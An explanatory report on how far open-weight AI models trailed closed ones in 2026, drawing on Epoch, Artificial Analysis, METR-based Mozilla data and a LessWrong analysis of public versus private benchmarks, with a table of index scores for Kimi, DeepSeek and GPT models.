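Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. That is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. What appears to be an earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points.

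*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different combined scale, Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. For each major open model, Raschka counted the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score to the release of the open model's parameters. K3 was 95 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the leading US open model, was 175. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters on 4 November.

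No better open model appeared, so the lag kept growing and reached 93 days by 3 December. K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag also depends on the starting date chosen. Customers could use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's service from 23 October, when the lag was 52 days, but could not download it until November. Raschka also notes that companies may reach a score privately before they release a model.

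Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task an AI model can complete about half the time. At a given date, the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could. Closed models had been doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so the lag was

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla found that open models were doubling theirs faster, every 3.9 months. Open models would catch up if both trends continued, which is a strong assumption.

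#### Public and private tests

Open models take longer to catch up on tests whose questions are secret. The team that runs WeirdML, a private coding test, compared open and closed models on 17 tests in *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. The team set score thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measured how long after a closed model an open model crossed each one. From about 110 such measurements, they estimated a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

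They suspect that developers of open models either train on leaked test questions or tune their models more closely to well-known tests. Both of the tests on which Moonshot claimed a world record are public, so by this reasoning they would tend to overstate K2.5's ability. In one of the private results, on ARC-AGI-2, K2.5 was the first open model to match a score that a closed model had set about ten months earlier.

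Private tests might also exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, some testers avoid the Chinese developers' own services and use other hosts, which may run the models less well. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and this could have raised closed models' scores. These problems could account for some of the difference between public and private tests, but the team could not measure how much.

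### Was January unusually close?

On the exam with tools, January is the only point in the table at which an open model had the highest score, and it led by only 0.2 points. On BrowseComp, open models were closer to the highest score in July than in January.

Epoch's index gives a broader picture. The table below uses its scores to compare the best open and closed models on five dates.

| Date (2026) | Best open model | Best closed model | Gap in points |
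|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | 7.7 |
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | 6.0 |
| 5 March | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | 9.5 |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | 6.1 |
| 23 April | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | 7.8 |

Moonshot's release of K2.5 narrowed the gap to less than the year's average of 8 points, but OpenAI then widened it. K2.6 brought it back down to almost the same level in April, and OpenAI widened it again. Mozilla puts the gap at five points on 1 September.

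The first closed model to reach K2.5's score on Epoch's index was apparently GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, so K2.5 lagged by 5.7 months, which is not especially close. But if K2.5 had scored one point lower, OpenAI's o3 would have matched it in April 2025, and the lag would have been more than nine months. Epoch's margin of error for K2.5's score runs from 145.1 to 154.6, so differences of a few months between individual models mean little.

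Open and closed models were closer in every month of 2026 than in 2023. SemiAnalysis scored models from 2023 on a scale where the best result on each test counts as 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, averaged 75.7, and the open model Llama 2 70B averaged 39.9.

Kimi was arguably closer to the leading US models in October 2026 than in January. In October, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points below Opus 5.5 and two above GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, wrote that no open model had scored so highly against the frontier before. K2.5 was also three points behind the leader in January, but that was on an older version of the index, and all three US rivals were ahead of it. By 4 December, K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*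 (2026).
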